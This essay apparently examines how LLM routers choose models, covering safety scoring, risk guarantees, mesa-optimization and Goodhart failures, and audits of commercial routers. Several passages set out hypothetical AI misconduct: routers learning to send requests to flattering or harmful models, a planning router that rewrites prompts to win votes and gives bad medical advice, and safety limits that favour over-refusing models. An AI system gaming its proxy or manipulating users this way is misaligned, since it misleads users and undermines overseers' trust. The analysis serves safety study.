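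The best token limit also differed between usefulness and security. Raising Qwen3-Coder-30B's limit from 10 to about 4,000 tokens increased its usefulness score from 10.4% to 79.4%, but its security score peaked at a limit of 120 tokens. A router like R2-Router, which chooses a token limit along with the model, could therefore waste money on security requests and get worse answers by setting the limit too high.

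Their router, SCRouter, predicts usefulness and security separately for each combination of model and token limit. A small classifier estimates the probability w that the request is a security request, and the router combines the two predictions:

quality = (1 − w) × usefulness + w × security.

It then picks the combination that maximizes (1 − μ) × quality − μ × cost, where μ is the cost weight and cost ranges from 0 to 1.

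In an invented example, model A has a predicted usefulness of 0.90 and a predicted security of 0.50, while model B has 0.60 and 0.95. If cost doesn't matter, the router picks B whenever w is above 0.4. Now suppose A costs 0.1, B costs 0.5, and the request is certainly harmful, so w is 1. The router still picks B when the cost weight μ is low, but once μ exceeds about 0.53 it picks A, which fails half the time. Even with a safety term, a high enough cost weight makes the router choose the cheaper, less safe model.

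The researchers tested SCRouter on 38,869 requests, including nine kinds of security requests, such as those about privacy, fairness and cyber risk, and requests for harmful help. On security requests, the largest version of SCRouter recovered 72% of the gap between random selection and an oracle, while R2-Router recovered 39%.

The next test used 2,753 requests from sources that the routers had not trained on. On the security requests, the three versions of SCRouter recovered 46% to 50% of the gap. Among routers that predict a single quality score, RADAR recovered 16% to 20%, R2-Router recovered 0.3%, and several others did worse than random selection. R2-Router recovered 32.5% on ordinary requests from new sources, so a router can seem to handle unfamiliar requests overall while failing on the dangerous ones.

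SCRouter trains its security model only on security requests and its usefulness model only on ordinary ones. If the classifier mistakes a harmless question, such as a novelist asking how a character might be poisoned, for a dangerous one, the router will favor a model for its safety even if that model refuses to answer. The nine kinds of security request also don't include requests from users in crisis, for whom a refusal would usually be the wrong response.

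### Hard limits

An operator who doesn't want to trade safety for money can exclude unsafe models before comparing the rest:

maximize predicted quality − λ × predicted cost, among models whose predicted chance of a harmful answer is at most α.

In the example, a limit of 10% rules out A for harmful requests, because A's chance of failure on them is 50%. The router then picks B regardless of the cost weight. If no model meets the limit, the operator needs another rule, such as blocking the request or passing it to a person.

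A hard limit on harm alone favors models that refuse too much. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) found in *False Floors* that the least harmful model in a pool of 44 refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. Operators who set such a limit should also measure how often models refuse harmless requests.

Some limits work outside the router's score, like OpenAI's rule that sent distressed ChatGPT users to a different model. *Anthropic Opus 5.5 Cuts Price but Silently Reroutes Agents* (Blake, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers can redirect some requests for Claude Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The reply includes the name of the model that answered, but developers who don't check that field can miss the change. Anthropic presumably uses older models here because a less capable model is less useful to someone with bad intentions.

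Moslem and Kelleher note that cascades can include safety measures on both requests and responses. Checking the response can catch harmful content that the router did not predict, but only after the operator has paid to generate it. The safety check can also use routing. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes SafeRoute, which uses a small safety model for most requests and a large one only for hard cases. This saves money but adds another prediction that can be wrong.

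### Cloudflare's label for stakes

Many high-stakes requests aren't harmful, and a model should answer them. A question about how much paracetamol a child can take is easy, so a router that selects models by difficulty would send it to the weak model. But a wrong answer to that question could do far more damage than a wrong answer about a film's release date.

A separate label for stakes can distinguish these two questions. One simple way to use it is to multiply the expected gain in quality by a stakes score v, and escalate when

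v × (strong model's predicted quality − weak model's) > λ × extra cost.

Suppose the strong model is 2 percentage points more likely to be right and costs 1.8 cents more, with λ at 0.05 per cent of cost. The right side is then 0.05 × 1.8 = 0.09. For the film question, v = 1 and the left side is 0.02, so the weak model answers. For the dose question, v = 10 and the left side is 0.20, so the router sends it to the strong model. Someone has to judge that an error about a dose is ten times as bad, but omitting the stakes score amounts to judging both errors equally bad.

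Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, announced Auto Router on September 30, 2026. Its classifier scores each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026). Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes the classifier as balancing expected quality against token costs. The product was in public beta that October.

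In Cloudflare's own benchmark, Auto Router's success rate was ten percentage points lower than that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. Whether that is a good trade depends on which additional tasks it failed. If the stakes label works, these should mostly be tasks where mistakes matter little, but checking this would require a separate success rate for high-stakes requests, not just an overall one.

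Eisele (2026), a software developer writing about automatic routing in general, points out in *Automatic Model Routing and Why I Want a Say* that when a cheaper model fails, repeated explanations and corrections can use up the money it saved, along with the user's time.

InfoQ reports that practitioners have also questioned whether a stakes label remains valid throughout a long agent session. The consequences of a task may be clear only from an early message, while the router scores each new one. *Auto router context and benchmarks*, LiteLLM's documentation for a different router, describes a user who asks for a plan to redesign a component and then writes "Yes, go ahead". A classifier given only the second message may rate it as simple, although it authorizes substantial work. The same could happen when someone mentions suicidal thoughts and, several messages later, asks an ordinary question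 about their medication.

A weakness of most published routers is that they treat each request in isolation, as *MultiTurnRoute* notes. LiteLLM addresses this by showing its classifier earlier messages. TrueFoundry's router lets a conversation move up to a stronger model but not back down. This keeps later messages from going to a weaker model, but one hard question early on makes the rest of the conversation more expensive.

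### Statistical guarantees and their limits

A predicted chance of harm may be wrong, so some researchers test the whole system on labeled requests to try to guarantee a limit on its error rate. Their main tool is conformal risk control, which sets a threshold that keeps the average rate of a given error below a chosen level α. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes a version for routing between a small model and several larger ones.

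Suppose an operator wants at most 5% of answers to be harmful and has 199 labeled requests. The operator relaxes the threshold, sending more requests to the cheap model, only while

(number of harmful answers + 1) / (199 + 1) ≤ 0.05,

which allows nine harmful answers. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next request goes badly. The method assumes that sending more requests to the cheap model never reduces harm, and that new requests come from the same mix as the labeled ones.

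Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average risk across all requests. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which studies models' calls to software tools, shows that the risk for a group can be as high as the overall limit, α, divided by the group's share of the total. If messages about self-harm made up 2% of requests, a system with an overall limit of 1% could mishandle half of them. Setting a separate limit for each group avoids this, but requires enough labeled examples of each.

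When the mix of requests changes, the guarantee weakens. The same paper proves that the risk can rise from α to at most

α + TV(old requests, new requests),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes give to any set of requests. If a new kind of request grows from nothing to 20% of a group's traffic and the rest stays the same, the distance is 0.20, so a 5% limit guarantees only 25%. Recalibrating on labeled examples of the new requests restores the original limit.

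Such failures also occur in practice. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tested these guarantees on tasks such as answering trivia questions, without a router. When the data changed gradually, a fixed threshold broke its limit in 15 of 25 configurations, while a continually adjusted threshold did so in one. When the researchers moved to a new dataset without recalibrating, both methods broke the limit in 14 of 16 runs. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new data, so they could meet a 10% limit only by declining to answer most of it.

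### Safety routers on new kinds of harm

A safety router will receive harmful requests of kinds that its builders did not foresee. Bhatti and Vaddina simulated this by training routers on some categories of harm and testing them on others, using 393 harmful requests in seven categories and answers from 44 models. The table compares the router's rate of harmful answers with the rates for two ways of using one model for every request.

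| Models in the pool | Router | Safest single model in the training data | Safest single model in the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.3% | 23.0% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 16.2% | 6.5% |
| 44 | 8.2% | 11.3% | 0.0% |

The last column requires hindsight, since an operator can't know in advance which model will do best on the test requests. The router looks like a failure compared with that model, but it looks slightly better than the model an operator could have chosen.

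But almost all of that gain came from choosing a better single model for all requests, rather than from matching requests to models. That choice accounted for 98.2% of the gain with two models in the pool, and all of it with larger pools. The router had learned to predict which models would respond harmfully to familiar kinds of request, but its predictions were much weaker on new kinds, so the tuning procedure made it rely on each model's average instead. When the researchers split the requests at random, so that every category appeared in training, the router sent different requests to different models and beat even the single model picked with hindsight.

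SCRouter's better results on new sources are consistent with this. Its new requests came from unfamiliar datasets but covered the same nine kinds of security request, whereas Bhatti and Vaddina held out whole categories of harm. SCRouter's score also measures improvement over random selection, which is easier to beat than the safest single model.

Routing helps even less when the danger appears after the router has chosen a model. For example, an agent may encounter malicious instructions in a web page or file while it works. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such cases, even a perfect router that chose before the task began would have reduced harmful outcomes by at most two percentage points, partly because one model in the pool already rarely produced them. Users can also deliberately steer routers, so the models in the pool need their own safeguards.

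These results suggest a simple baseline that detects dangerous requests and sends them all to the model that handled them best in earlier tests. Any safety router should have to outperform it. SCRouter's classifier distinguished security requests from ordinary ones well, even on new sources, so detecting dangerous requests may be easier than predicting which of many models will respond safely to each one.

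## Whether a router is an optimizer that needs its own alignment scrutiny

Every learned router is a product of optimization, because training adjusted it to maximize its target. Most routers also pick the highest-scoring option each time they run. Few, if any, plan how to reach a goal. People use "optimizer" to describe all three properties, but each raises a different concern.

### Being optimized and optimizing

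*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what it optimizes for. It calls a system an optimizer only if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap holds water in a bottle but runs no search, so it isn't an optimizer, though the person who searched for a good design was. Image classifiers generally aren't optimizers either, since training does the searching and the finished network only maps pictures to labels.

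Training can also produce a network that runs its own search, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer. Its objective may differ from the training target. In their example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may instead learn to reach red things, and it would then navigate skillfully to the wrong place in a maze with blue doors. Inner alignment means matching the learned objective to the training target, and outer alignment means matching the training target to what the developers intended.

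The usual routing rule, predicted quality minus λ times cost, technically meets this definition, because it scores every model in the pool and picks the highest. But a programmer wrote that search, and it covers perhaps 20 options. Training produced only the predictor that supplies the scores, which is much like an image classifier. Such a router can fail because its predictions are wrong or because its target is poor, and the second failure is an outer alignment problem. "Accuracy hacking", for example, results from the target that builders wrote down and doesn't require a hidden goal.

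Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* argues that the definition leaves out an important kind of optimization. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each, and only its final output matters. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt, and every decision counts. Demski counts bandit problems as control because each trial has real consequences. A chess program is a controller with a search inside it, since it considers many possible moves before choosing one, but every move it plays affects the real game.

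By these definitions, a one-shot router is close to what Demski calls a filter, a weak form of selection that makes a single pass. It selects among forecasts instead of finished answers, so the accuracy of those forecasts limits how well it can choose. The table compares several designs from earlier sections.

| Router | What it does with a request | Search when it runs |
|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM's classifiers | Forecast one probability and compare it with a threshold | Almost none |
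| Frick and colleagues' router with a cost cap | Scores each model, then solves a linear program | Hand-written, over the pool |
| R2-Router | Scores 240 combinations of model and length | Hand-written, over the combinations |
| A bandit router | Scores each model and learns from the result | Hand-written, and each choice affects later ones |
| Router-R1 | Writes out its reasoning, queries models and answers | Possibly learned |

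A router can do harm without being a mesa-optimizer. Demski points out that a system resembling a thermostat or a plant could push strongly toward a bad outcome without any internal search. The outcome could be severe even though the system would not plan to deceive anyone.

### Whether a planning router would learn to search

Router-R1, built by Zhang and colleagues, is the most likely mesa-optimizer in the table, but we can't tell from its behavior whether it is one, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. They acknowledge that the lack of a precise definition makes any particular network hard to classify.

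They do suggest conditions that favor learned search, starting with variety in the tasks. In their simple model, P is the total optimization that training can apply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. N is the number of tasks that each need a different approach. If the trained system itself does x bits of search on every task, and training has to spend f(x) bits to produce that ability, each task receives

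(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose training can apply 1,000,000 bits of optimization in total, and building a system that can do 10 bits of search on each task uses 500,000 of them. With 10,000 tasks, a system without search gets 100 bits per task and one with search gets 60. With a million tasks, the system without search gets 1 bit per task and the one with search gets 10.5. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it explains why training on varied tasks might favor a system that searches over one that relies on rules of thumb.

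A one-shot router sees varied requests too, but its whole output is a choice of model. With 20 models, that choice carries only 4.3 bits per request, which leaves little for a search to improve. Router-R1's output is much richer because it writes its own text, and it can refer back to earlier steps. Hubinger and colleagues expect this kind of memory to make learned search easier. But Router-R1's additional training covered only 14,000 factual questions, and a few standard ways of splitting a question would handle many of them.

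### Approved models in a combination nobody approved

The case for examining a router separately is that acceptable models can form an unacceptable system. Suppose a company accepts a model only if at most 5% of its answers flatter the user at the expense of the truth, and requests are split equally among ten topics. Twenty models pass. Each flatters users on half of the requests in one topic and never in the others, so its overall rate is exactly 5%. Each topic has two models that flatter users on it.

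In a hypothetical pool of models, a router that picks at random gives flattering answers to 5% of requests. If voters like flattery, a router trained on their votes could raise that rate to 50% by learning which models flatter on which topics and sending each request to a model that flatters on its topic. A router trained on labels that penalize flattery could use the same pool to reduce the rate to zero. The company's review of individual models would give the same result in all three cases.

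Frick and colleagues' router scored 25 points above the best model in its pool, which shows that a combination of models can please people more than any one of them. The builder of such a router can estimate its leaderboard score before release, and so can easily compare versions by expected popularity. But nothing suggests that this router gained its lead through flattery. On LiveBench, whose questions have checkable answers, a version with spending caps roughly matched or beat the best single model at every budget tried.

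### A limit on one-shot routers

The main argument against separate scrutiny is that a one-shot router can only return answers that the models in its pool would have given anyway. Its influence has an exact limit. The derivation below is original reasoning, not a published result about routers.

For some request, let p_m(y) be the probability that model m gives the answer y. Choosing among M models uniformly at random produces that answer with probability

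u(y) = (1/M) × sum over m of p_m(y).

Random choice is a natural baseline, and Demski also suggests judging a selection process against a randomly chosen option. If the router picks model m with probability π_m, its own probability of giving the answer is

r(y) = sum over m of π_m × p_m(y).

No π_m is greater than 1, so r(y) is at most the sum of all the p_m(y), which equals M × u(y). The router can therefore make an answer at most M times as likely as random choice would. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of r from u is the average of log(r(y)/u(y)) over the router's answers, so it is at most log M. This limit is 0.69 nats for two models and about 3 nats for 20.

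A router reaches the limit on divergence only when it always picks the same model for a request and no other model would give that model's answers. If every model answers "Paris", the divergence is zero whichever model the router picks. Training a language model directly to please people has no such limit, because training can make the model give answers that were practically impossible before.

The limit also applies to each request separately. In a conversation of ten messages, a router that chooses again at each message can diverge by up to 30 nats from one that chooses at random. Some conversations could then be 20^10, or about ten trillion, times as likely as under random routing, so the limit rules out very little.

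### One bad model in the pool

Even for a single request, 3 nats can be enough to make a safe system dangerous. Suppose 19 models refuse a harmful request and one always complies. Choosing a model at random gives harmful help 5% of the time. A router that always picks the model that complies raises this to 100% without exceeding the 3-nat limit. In Kassem and colleagues' experiment, the matrix factorization router raised the rate of harmful help on plain prompts from 50% to 96%, even though the pool had only two models.

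Divergence measures how far the router's choices are from random, but it doesn't measure how much damage they do. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on how often very large gaps between the proxy and the goal occur. When such gaps are relatively common, optimizing the proxy can make results on the goal worse, rather than just no longer improving them. If one model in a pool occasionally gives a disastrous answer that voters like, a small shift toward that model may do more damage than a large shift between two harmless ones.

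On any request, a one-shot router is no more likely to give a harmful answer than the worst model in its pool would be. If every model gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time on every kind of request, the router does too, whatever its target. A low average across all requests doesn't guarantee this, because the router can send each model mostly the requests it handles worst, as in the flattery example.

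### Errors that selection makes worse

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) names and models the four kinds of proxy failure listed in the first section. Two of them, regressional and extremal Goodhart, can arise from selection alone, so they can affect even the simplest router.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest proxy also favors large positive errors. If 20 models are equally good and the router's forecasts for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the highest forecast will be about 9 points too high on average, compared with about 3 points for two models. This overestimate is harmless when the models are equally good and cost the same. But if the forecasts for a new model are noisier than the rest, the router will choose that model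 too often, even when it is slightly worse.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that no imperfect measure can avoid this effect, but *Embedded Agency* describes it as the easiest of the four to deal with, because statistics can correct for expected error. For example, if forecast errors vary as much as the true differences between models, the builder should halve every forecast lead before weighing it against cost.

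In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. Suppose answers improve with length up to 500 words and then get worse, but no model in the training pool writes more than 500. A router that judges unfamiliar models from their past answers might learn that longer is better. It would work well until the operator added a model that writes 2,000 words. *Embedded Agency* describes this failure as harder to anticipate, because behavior can change sharply with little warning. A fixed pool offers some protection, since the router can't select anything more extreme than the pool's most extreme model.

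### Routers that rewrite the request

The log M limit assumes that every model receives the user's request unchanged. R2-Router breaks this assumption by adding a length instruction, but the number of possible instructions is small. Treating each of its 240 combinations of model and instruction as a separate model gives a limit of log 240, or about 5.5 nats.

The calculation stops being useful for a router that writes its own queries. A 20-token query drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows a divergence of up to 216 nats, and the baseline would be a random string of tokens that no one would send. Router-R1 also writes the final answer itself, so it may give an answer that no model in the pool would have given to the original question.

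Suppose a user asks whether to stop taking a medicine because they feel better. A planning router that had learned to win votes might prompt a model to list reasons for stopping, then present the list as the answer. The model's response to that prompt would be accurate and would pass review, but the user would still get bad advice. Zhang and colleagues' reward would not encourage this, because it depends on matching known answers.

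Rewriting also makes causal Goodhart possible, where whoever uses the proxy intervenes in what produces it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the measure without teaching them anything. A router could do much the same by adding "use headings and sound confident" to every request, if voters reward that style. A one-shot router might favor models that already write this way, but it couldn't make other models do so.

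### Developers who tune models to win traffic

The limit also assumes that the pool stays the same. A popular router controls how much business each model gets, which gives developers a reason to raise their models' scores on its target. Manheim and Garrabrant classify this as adversarial Goodhart and call the version caused by incentives the cobra effect, after a story like the one about Hanoi's rats but with a bounty on cobras in colonial India. In their notation, the incentive changes another party's goal from G to G + M, where M is the measure. Here, a developer who once wanted only a good model now also wants a high score from the router.

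The best evidence of such behavior comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025), which found that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard let some companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. This practice can raise a score even if the versions are identical, because scores vary by chance. When the researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If developers chose which results to publish in this way, a router trained on the published votes would overrate their models.

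Singh and colleagues also tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, varying only the share that came from the Arena. They compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
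|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on the MMLU exam fell slightly. A router trained on similar judgments would send far more traffic to the third version than to the first, although the third did no better on the exam. Singh and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that models risk overfitting to the Arena. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a similar concern about models that fit the formats and subjects popular there.

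Some of the gain may be real, however. Training on the kinds of requests people make should improve a model's answers to them, and exam scores might not reflect that improvement. Of the prompts the researchers received from the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so a model trained on one month's data also has an advantage in the next. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the identical-copies test and the training experiment don't depend on their view of Arena's policies.

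Developers can also adapt to the cost term. *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025) models how providers set prices to maximize profit when those prices affect where requests go. In the first section's example with λ at 0.10, the weak model scores 0.78 at a price of 0.2 cents and the strong model scores 0.70. The weak model's provider could charge almost 1 cent, nearly five times as much, and still get every request. The provider would then take most of the savings, even though the router was following its rule.

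Some designs try to account for such incentives. In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026), providers estimate how well their own models will do, which they may know better than a central router does. The design keeps an independent evaluator to discourage exaggeration, and the paper proves that, under its assumptions about errors, honest bidding is each provider's best strategy.

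The router's owner may also have interests that differ from the users'. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) models a subscription company that routes tasks between a standard and a reasoning model and wants to keep its costs low without losing subscribers. In some conditions, the company gains by deliberately slowing responses, because impatient users abandon expensive tasks. The router then does what its owner wants but serves its users badly. This is a theoretical result, not an observation of any company.

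### Drexler on coordinating separate services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that advanced AI could consist of many specialized services instead of one general agent, with some services coordinating others. Drexler expected this arrangement to become common, and a router is a simple case of it. He sees little to gain from modeling a stable, episodic service as an agent that tries to shape the future. Optimizing a translation system for quality and efficiency, for instance, would focus its computation on translation alone. By the same reasoning, stronger optimization of a router should make it better at choosing models without giving it goals beyond the request.

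Drexler also argues that a system of services is not equivalent to a single agent maximizing a utility function, but he calls for more study of how to prevent agent-like behavior from emerging. Hubinger and colleagues similarly suggest that building many narrow services might make mesa-optimizers less likely. But the coordinator of those services still faces the full variety of requests, and in their model that variety favors learned search. Search is of little use to a coordinator that only picks a name from a list, but it is more useful if the coordinator divides up tasks and writes instructions.

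Drexler's argument depends on a system being "stable" and "episodic". A one-shot router with fixed settings is both. ChatGPT's original router was less stable because it kept learning from its users. A router rewarded for whether people return the next day would not be episodic, since its target would extend beyond the current request. It could score well by choosing a model that leaves a task half finished, so the user has to come back.

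## How a router's target can be inspected, tested and changed

People choose a router's quality labels and cost weight, so these are easier to inspect than a goal a network might have learned by itself. The builder could publish them. To predict a router's choices, an outsider would also need the list of models in the pool, the retraining schedule and a log of which model answered each request. OpenAI and Microsoft have each disclosed only part of this information. OpenAI named the three signals behind ChatGPT's original router but not their weights. Microsoft explains how its router trades quality against cost, but not how it measures quality.

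### What Microsoft discloses about its model router

Microsoft offers its model router to software developers through the Azure cloud service. According to Microsoft's November 2026 post *Model router in Foundry Models*, the router first drops any model that can't serve the request, for example because it doesn't accept images. It then estimates how well each remaining model would answer and picks one based on the customer's chosen setting. The table adds details from Microsoft's earlier technical guide.

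| What an outsider needs | What Microsoft discloses |
|---|---|
| Quality labels | The number and subjects of the training examples ("hundreds of thousands", including code and mathematics), but not who or what graded them |
| Cost trade-off | Three settings, with examples of how much quality each gives up |
| Pool | A full list of models |
| Retraining | That the training data keeps growing, but no schedule |
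| Log of choices | The name of the model that answered, in every response |

The missing information about labels matters most because, if a judge graded the training answers, the router may have learned the judge's biases. Even the "Quality" setting, which ignores cost, wouldn't remove those biases.

Microsoft is more open about cost. In the default "Balanced" setting, its router picks the cheapest model whose predicted quality is within about 1% to 2% of the best for that prompt. For the "Cost" setting, Microsoft gives the example of 5% to 6%. Unlike a cost weight, such a tolerance ignores the size of the saving. The router picks a slightly worse model to save a hundredth of a cent, but never picks one just outside the tolerance, however much money that would save. When the best model is rarely wrong, the tolerance can also multiply the error rate, as can the percentage targets that Elbakoury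 and colleagues warn against.

The log also has limits. The sample response in Microsoft's instructions names the chosen model but gives no scores for the others, so a customer can't tell whether the choice was close or whether cost decided it. Some choices also depend on earlier ones, because a new feature means the router can stay with the previous model in a long conversation to reuse text that the model has already processed, provided that its predicted quality is comparable to that of the alternatives.

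### Forty-three models under one version number

In December 2025, Microsoft listed 18 models for version 2025-11-18 of its *model-router*, then the latest, and described each version's pool of models as fixed. By mid-2026 it was adding models to that version without changing the version number. The catalog entry now lists 43 models for it, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) describes one such change in August. The pool gained Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family and lost four older models. Microsoft's announcement included no accuracy figures. Customers on the default settings received the new pool automatically, while those who had restricted the router to a subset of models had to add the new ones themselves.

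Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer quoted by InfoQ, warns that "API stability and behavioral stability are different things." A customer's software may keep working after the router's pool of models changes, while the answers differ in style, accuracy or rate of refusal.

Microsoft recommends that customers compare its model router with a single model on at least 100 of their own prompts. A judge scores the answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and helpfulness, and compares them in both orders to cancel position bias. Microsoft's *How to run evals for the model router* (2026) introduces free software that runs this comparison, records which model produced each answer and includes the router's fee in the cost.

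A test with 100 prompts is too small to measure the loss that the Balanced setting is designed to accept. If the router or the comparison model, but not both, is right on 10% of prompts, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about 6 percentage points with 100 prompts and 2 points with 1,000. The recommended test also relies on a judge instead of experts. If a similar judge labeled the router's training data, the test could repeat that judge's bias.

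### What router leaderboards would catch

Public evaluations offer an outside check, but they measure different things. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranks routers on 8,400 questions from 23 datasets, without user votes. It measures accuracy, cost, delay, how often the router picks the cheapest model that answers correctly, and whether its choice stays the same when a question is reworded or contains typos.

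Their main score combines accuracy A with a cheapness score C:

score = (1 + β) × A × C / (β × A + C).

C runs from 0 to 1 and falls by the same amount each time the cost doubles. With β at its default of 0.1, accuracy counts for much more than cost. For a router that is right 70% of the time, a rise in cost from $1 to $2 per 1,000 questions cancels out an accuracy gain of about 1.5 points. The leaderboard's cost weight may therefore differ from an operator's.

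Azure's router ranked first overall in RouterArena's 2025 results, although it ranked ninth of eleven for keeping the same choice when the prompt's wording changed. RouterArena compares routers with one another and with an oracle, but not with random mixing. The high rank therefore doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' later finding that the router did worse than random mixing between two well-chosen models.

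*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects results for 33 models on 21 datasets. It compares routers with an oracle, the best single model and a baseline that picks a model from the pool at random. The random baseline is easier to beat than random mixing between two good models, because it also uses the bad ones. The best single model is harder to beat than the random baseline, and the leading routers beat it by up to 4%. OpenRouter's accuracy was 24.7% lower than the best single model's, in relative terms, but the researchers couldn't change OpenRouter's pool of models, so the result reflects that pool as well as its routing.

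Lai, Hu and Ye (2026), in *RouteJudge*, rank routers by user votes instead of answer keys, which they argue miss differences in what users want. When a user submits a request and a budget, each router names a model. The two models named most often both answer the request, and the user picks the better answer without seeing which model wrote it. Every router that named the winning model gets credit.

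By June 8, 2026, the site had collected only 109 votes, and RouteLLM's matrix factorization router was in first place. Even a router that took part in every comparison would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the order of most of the 19 routers could easily change. The method also favors consensus, because if only one router picks an unusual model that suits a request, that model won't be one of the two that answer, and the router gets no credit.

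RouterArena is the most likely of these evaluations to expose a router that favors liked but wrong answers, because the router would lose accuracy and gain nothing from its answers being liked. LLMRouterBench would mostly expose it too, but one of its datasets, ArenaHard, relies on a judge's preferences, so the results on that dataset should be examined separately. RouteJudge would give the router a higher score for favoring these answers.

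Low accuracy on a leaderboard doesn't show why a router chose badly. It may have the wrong target, or it may make poor forecasts. Distinguishing the two requires both preferences and expert grades for the same answers. RouteJudge keeps the answers alongside the votes, so experts could grade them later. The votes and grades would also supply the two kinds of label that Meta-Router's correction needs.

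### Routers that pass an audit and then fail

An operator with good labels can still choose the wrong router. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (Hu, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies operators who promise to keep the error rate on answered requests below a limit and to answer at least a certain share of requests. Without the second promise, a router could reduce its errors by declining anything difficult.

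Suppose the operator tests many router configurations on a sample of requests and deploys the cheapest one that meets both limits. Cheap configurations tend to be close to the limits, and some pass only by luck. With a limit of 30%, a configuration whose true error rate is 31% will pass a test on 400 answered requests about a third of the time. If the operator tests ten such configurations and their results are independent, at least one will almost certainly pass, and the operator will then deploy a router whose true error rate is above the limit. This is regressional Goodhart, with configurations in place of models.

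Hu and colleagues measured how often this happens on 19 groups of tasks from RouterBench. They built the configurations on 20% of the data, audited them on another 20% and tested the chosen one on the remaining 60%. They tried error limits of 30%, 50% and 70%, and required the router to answer at least 40% or 60% of requests. Some configuration passed the audit in 91.8% of cases, but the cheapest one that passed broke at least one limit in 32.2% of its deployments. The average violation was about 3 percentage points. Configurations failed more often by answering too few requests than by making too many errors.

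The proposed correction, MARC, requires stronger evidence. In its practical version, a program redraws the audit sample 1,000 times to estimate how much each configuration's results could vary by chance. A configuration qualifies only if it meets both limits by at least 5 percentage points after allowing for this variation. MARC then picks the one with the largest margin from the qualifying configurations that cost at most 25% more than the cheapest. If none qualifies, the operator deploys nothing.

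| Rule for choosing a configuration | Deployed a router | Broke a limit when deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that passes | 91.8% | 32.2% |
| Fixed margin of 10 points | 86.3% | 1.8% |
| MARC, practical version | 85.8% | 0.7% |
| Learn-then-Test, a formal statistical method | 78.4% | 0.1% |

MARC's improvement comes mostly from choosing a different configuration, which it did in 77% of cases. The safer routers it deployed cost, on average, about 2.4 times as much per request as those deployed by the rule that picks the cheapest passing router, although the two rules did not deploy routers for exactly the same tasks. A fixed margin of 10 points worked nearly as well and needs no redrawing, so an operator could reasonably start with that.

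Learned routers had a similar problem. In a test with 48 settings of one router design, the cheapest passing setting failed in 334 of 983 deployments, while the setting MARC chose failed in 31 of 828. MARC's failures were slightly larger on average, about 7 percentage points compared with 6.

These audits check whether a router meets its limits, but not whether those limits are based on the right measure. An operator who counts an answer as an error only when users dislike it could pass a strict audit with a router that often returns wrong answers. The experiments also used stored benchmark answers, so the requests and models did not change between the audit and the test the way they could in a live service.

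### Arch-Router's written policies

Another way to make a router's target visible is to take the judgment of model quality out of training. In *Arch-Router* (Tran, Paracha and colleagues, 2025), people write routing policies in plain language and assign a model to each one. A law firm might assign a cheap model to "summarize a contract" and a strong one to "find risks in a contract". The router reads the conversation and the policies and outputs the name of the policy that fits best. A separate table then maps that name to the assigned model.

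Arch-Router is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its builders trained it on about 43,000 examples, each with a conversation, a list of policies and the name of the correct policy. Language models wrote the policies and conversations, and other language models checked them. The builders then made the examples harder by adding irrelevant messages, misleading policies and sudden changes of subject. Training rewards the router only for naming the correct policy, so the target doesn't include the quality or popularity of a model's answers.

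Arch-Router averaged 93.17% at matching requests to policies across four public datasets, compared with 92.79% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger model. It got every message right in 88.5% of conversations, compared with 87.5% for Claude. It made mistakes most often on the first message, when it had the least context. These scores don't measure how well the assigned models answer.

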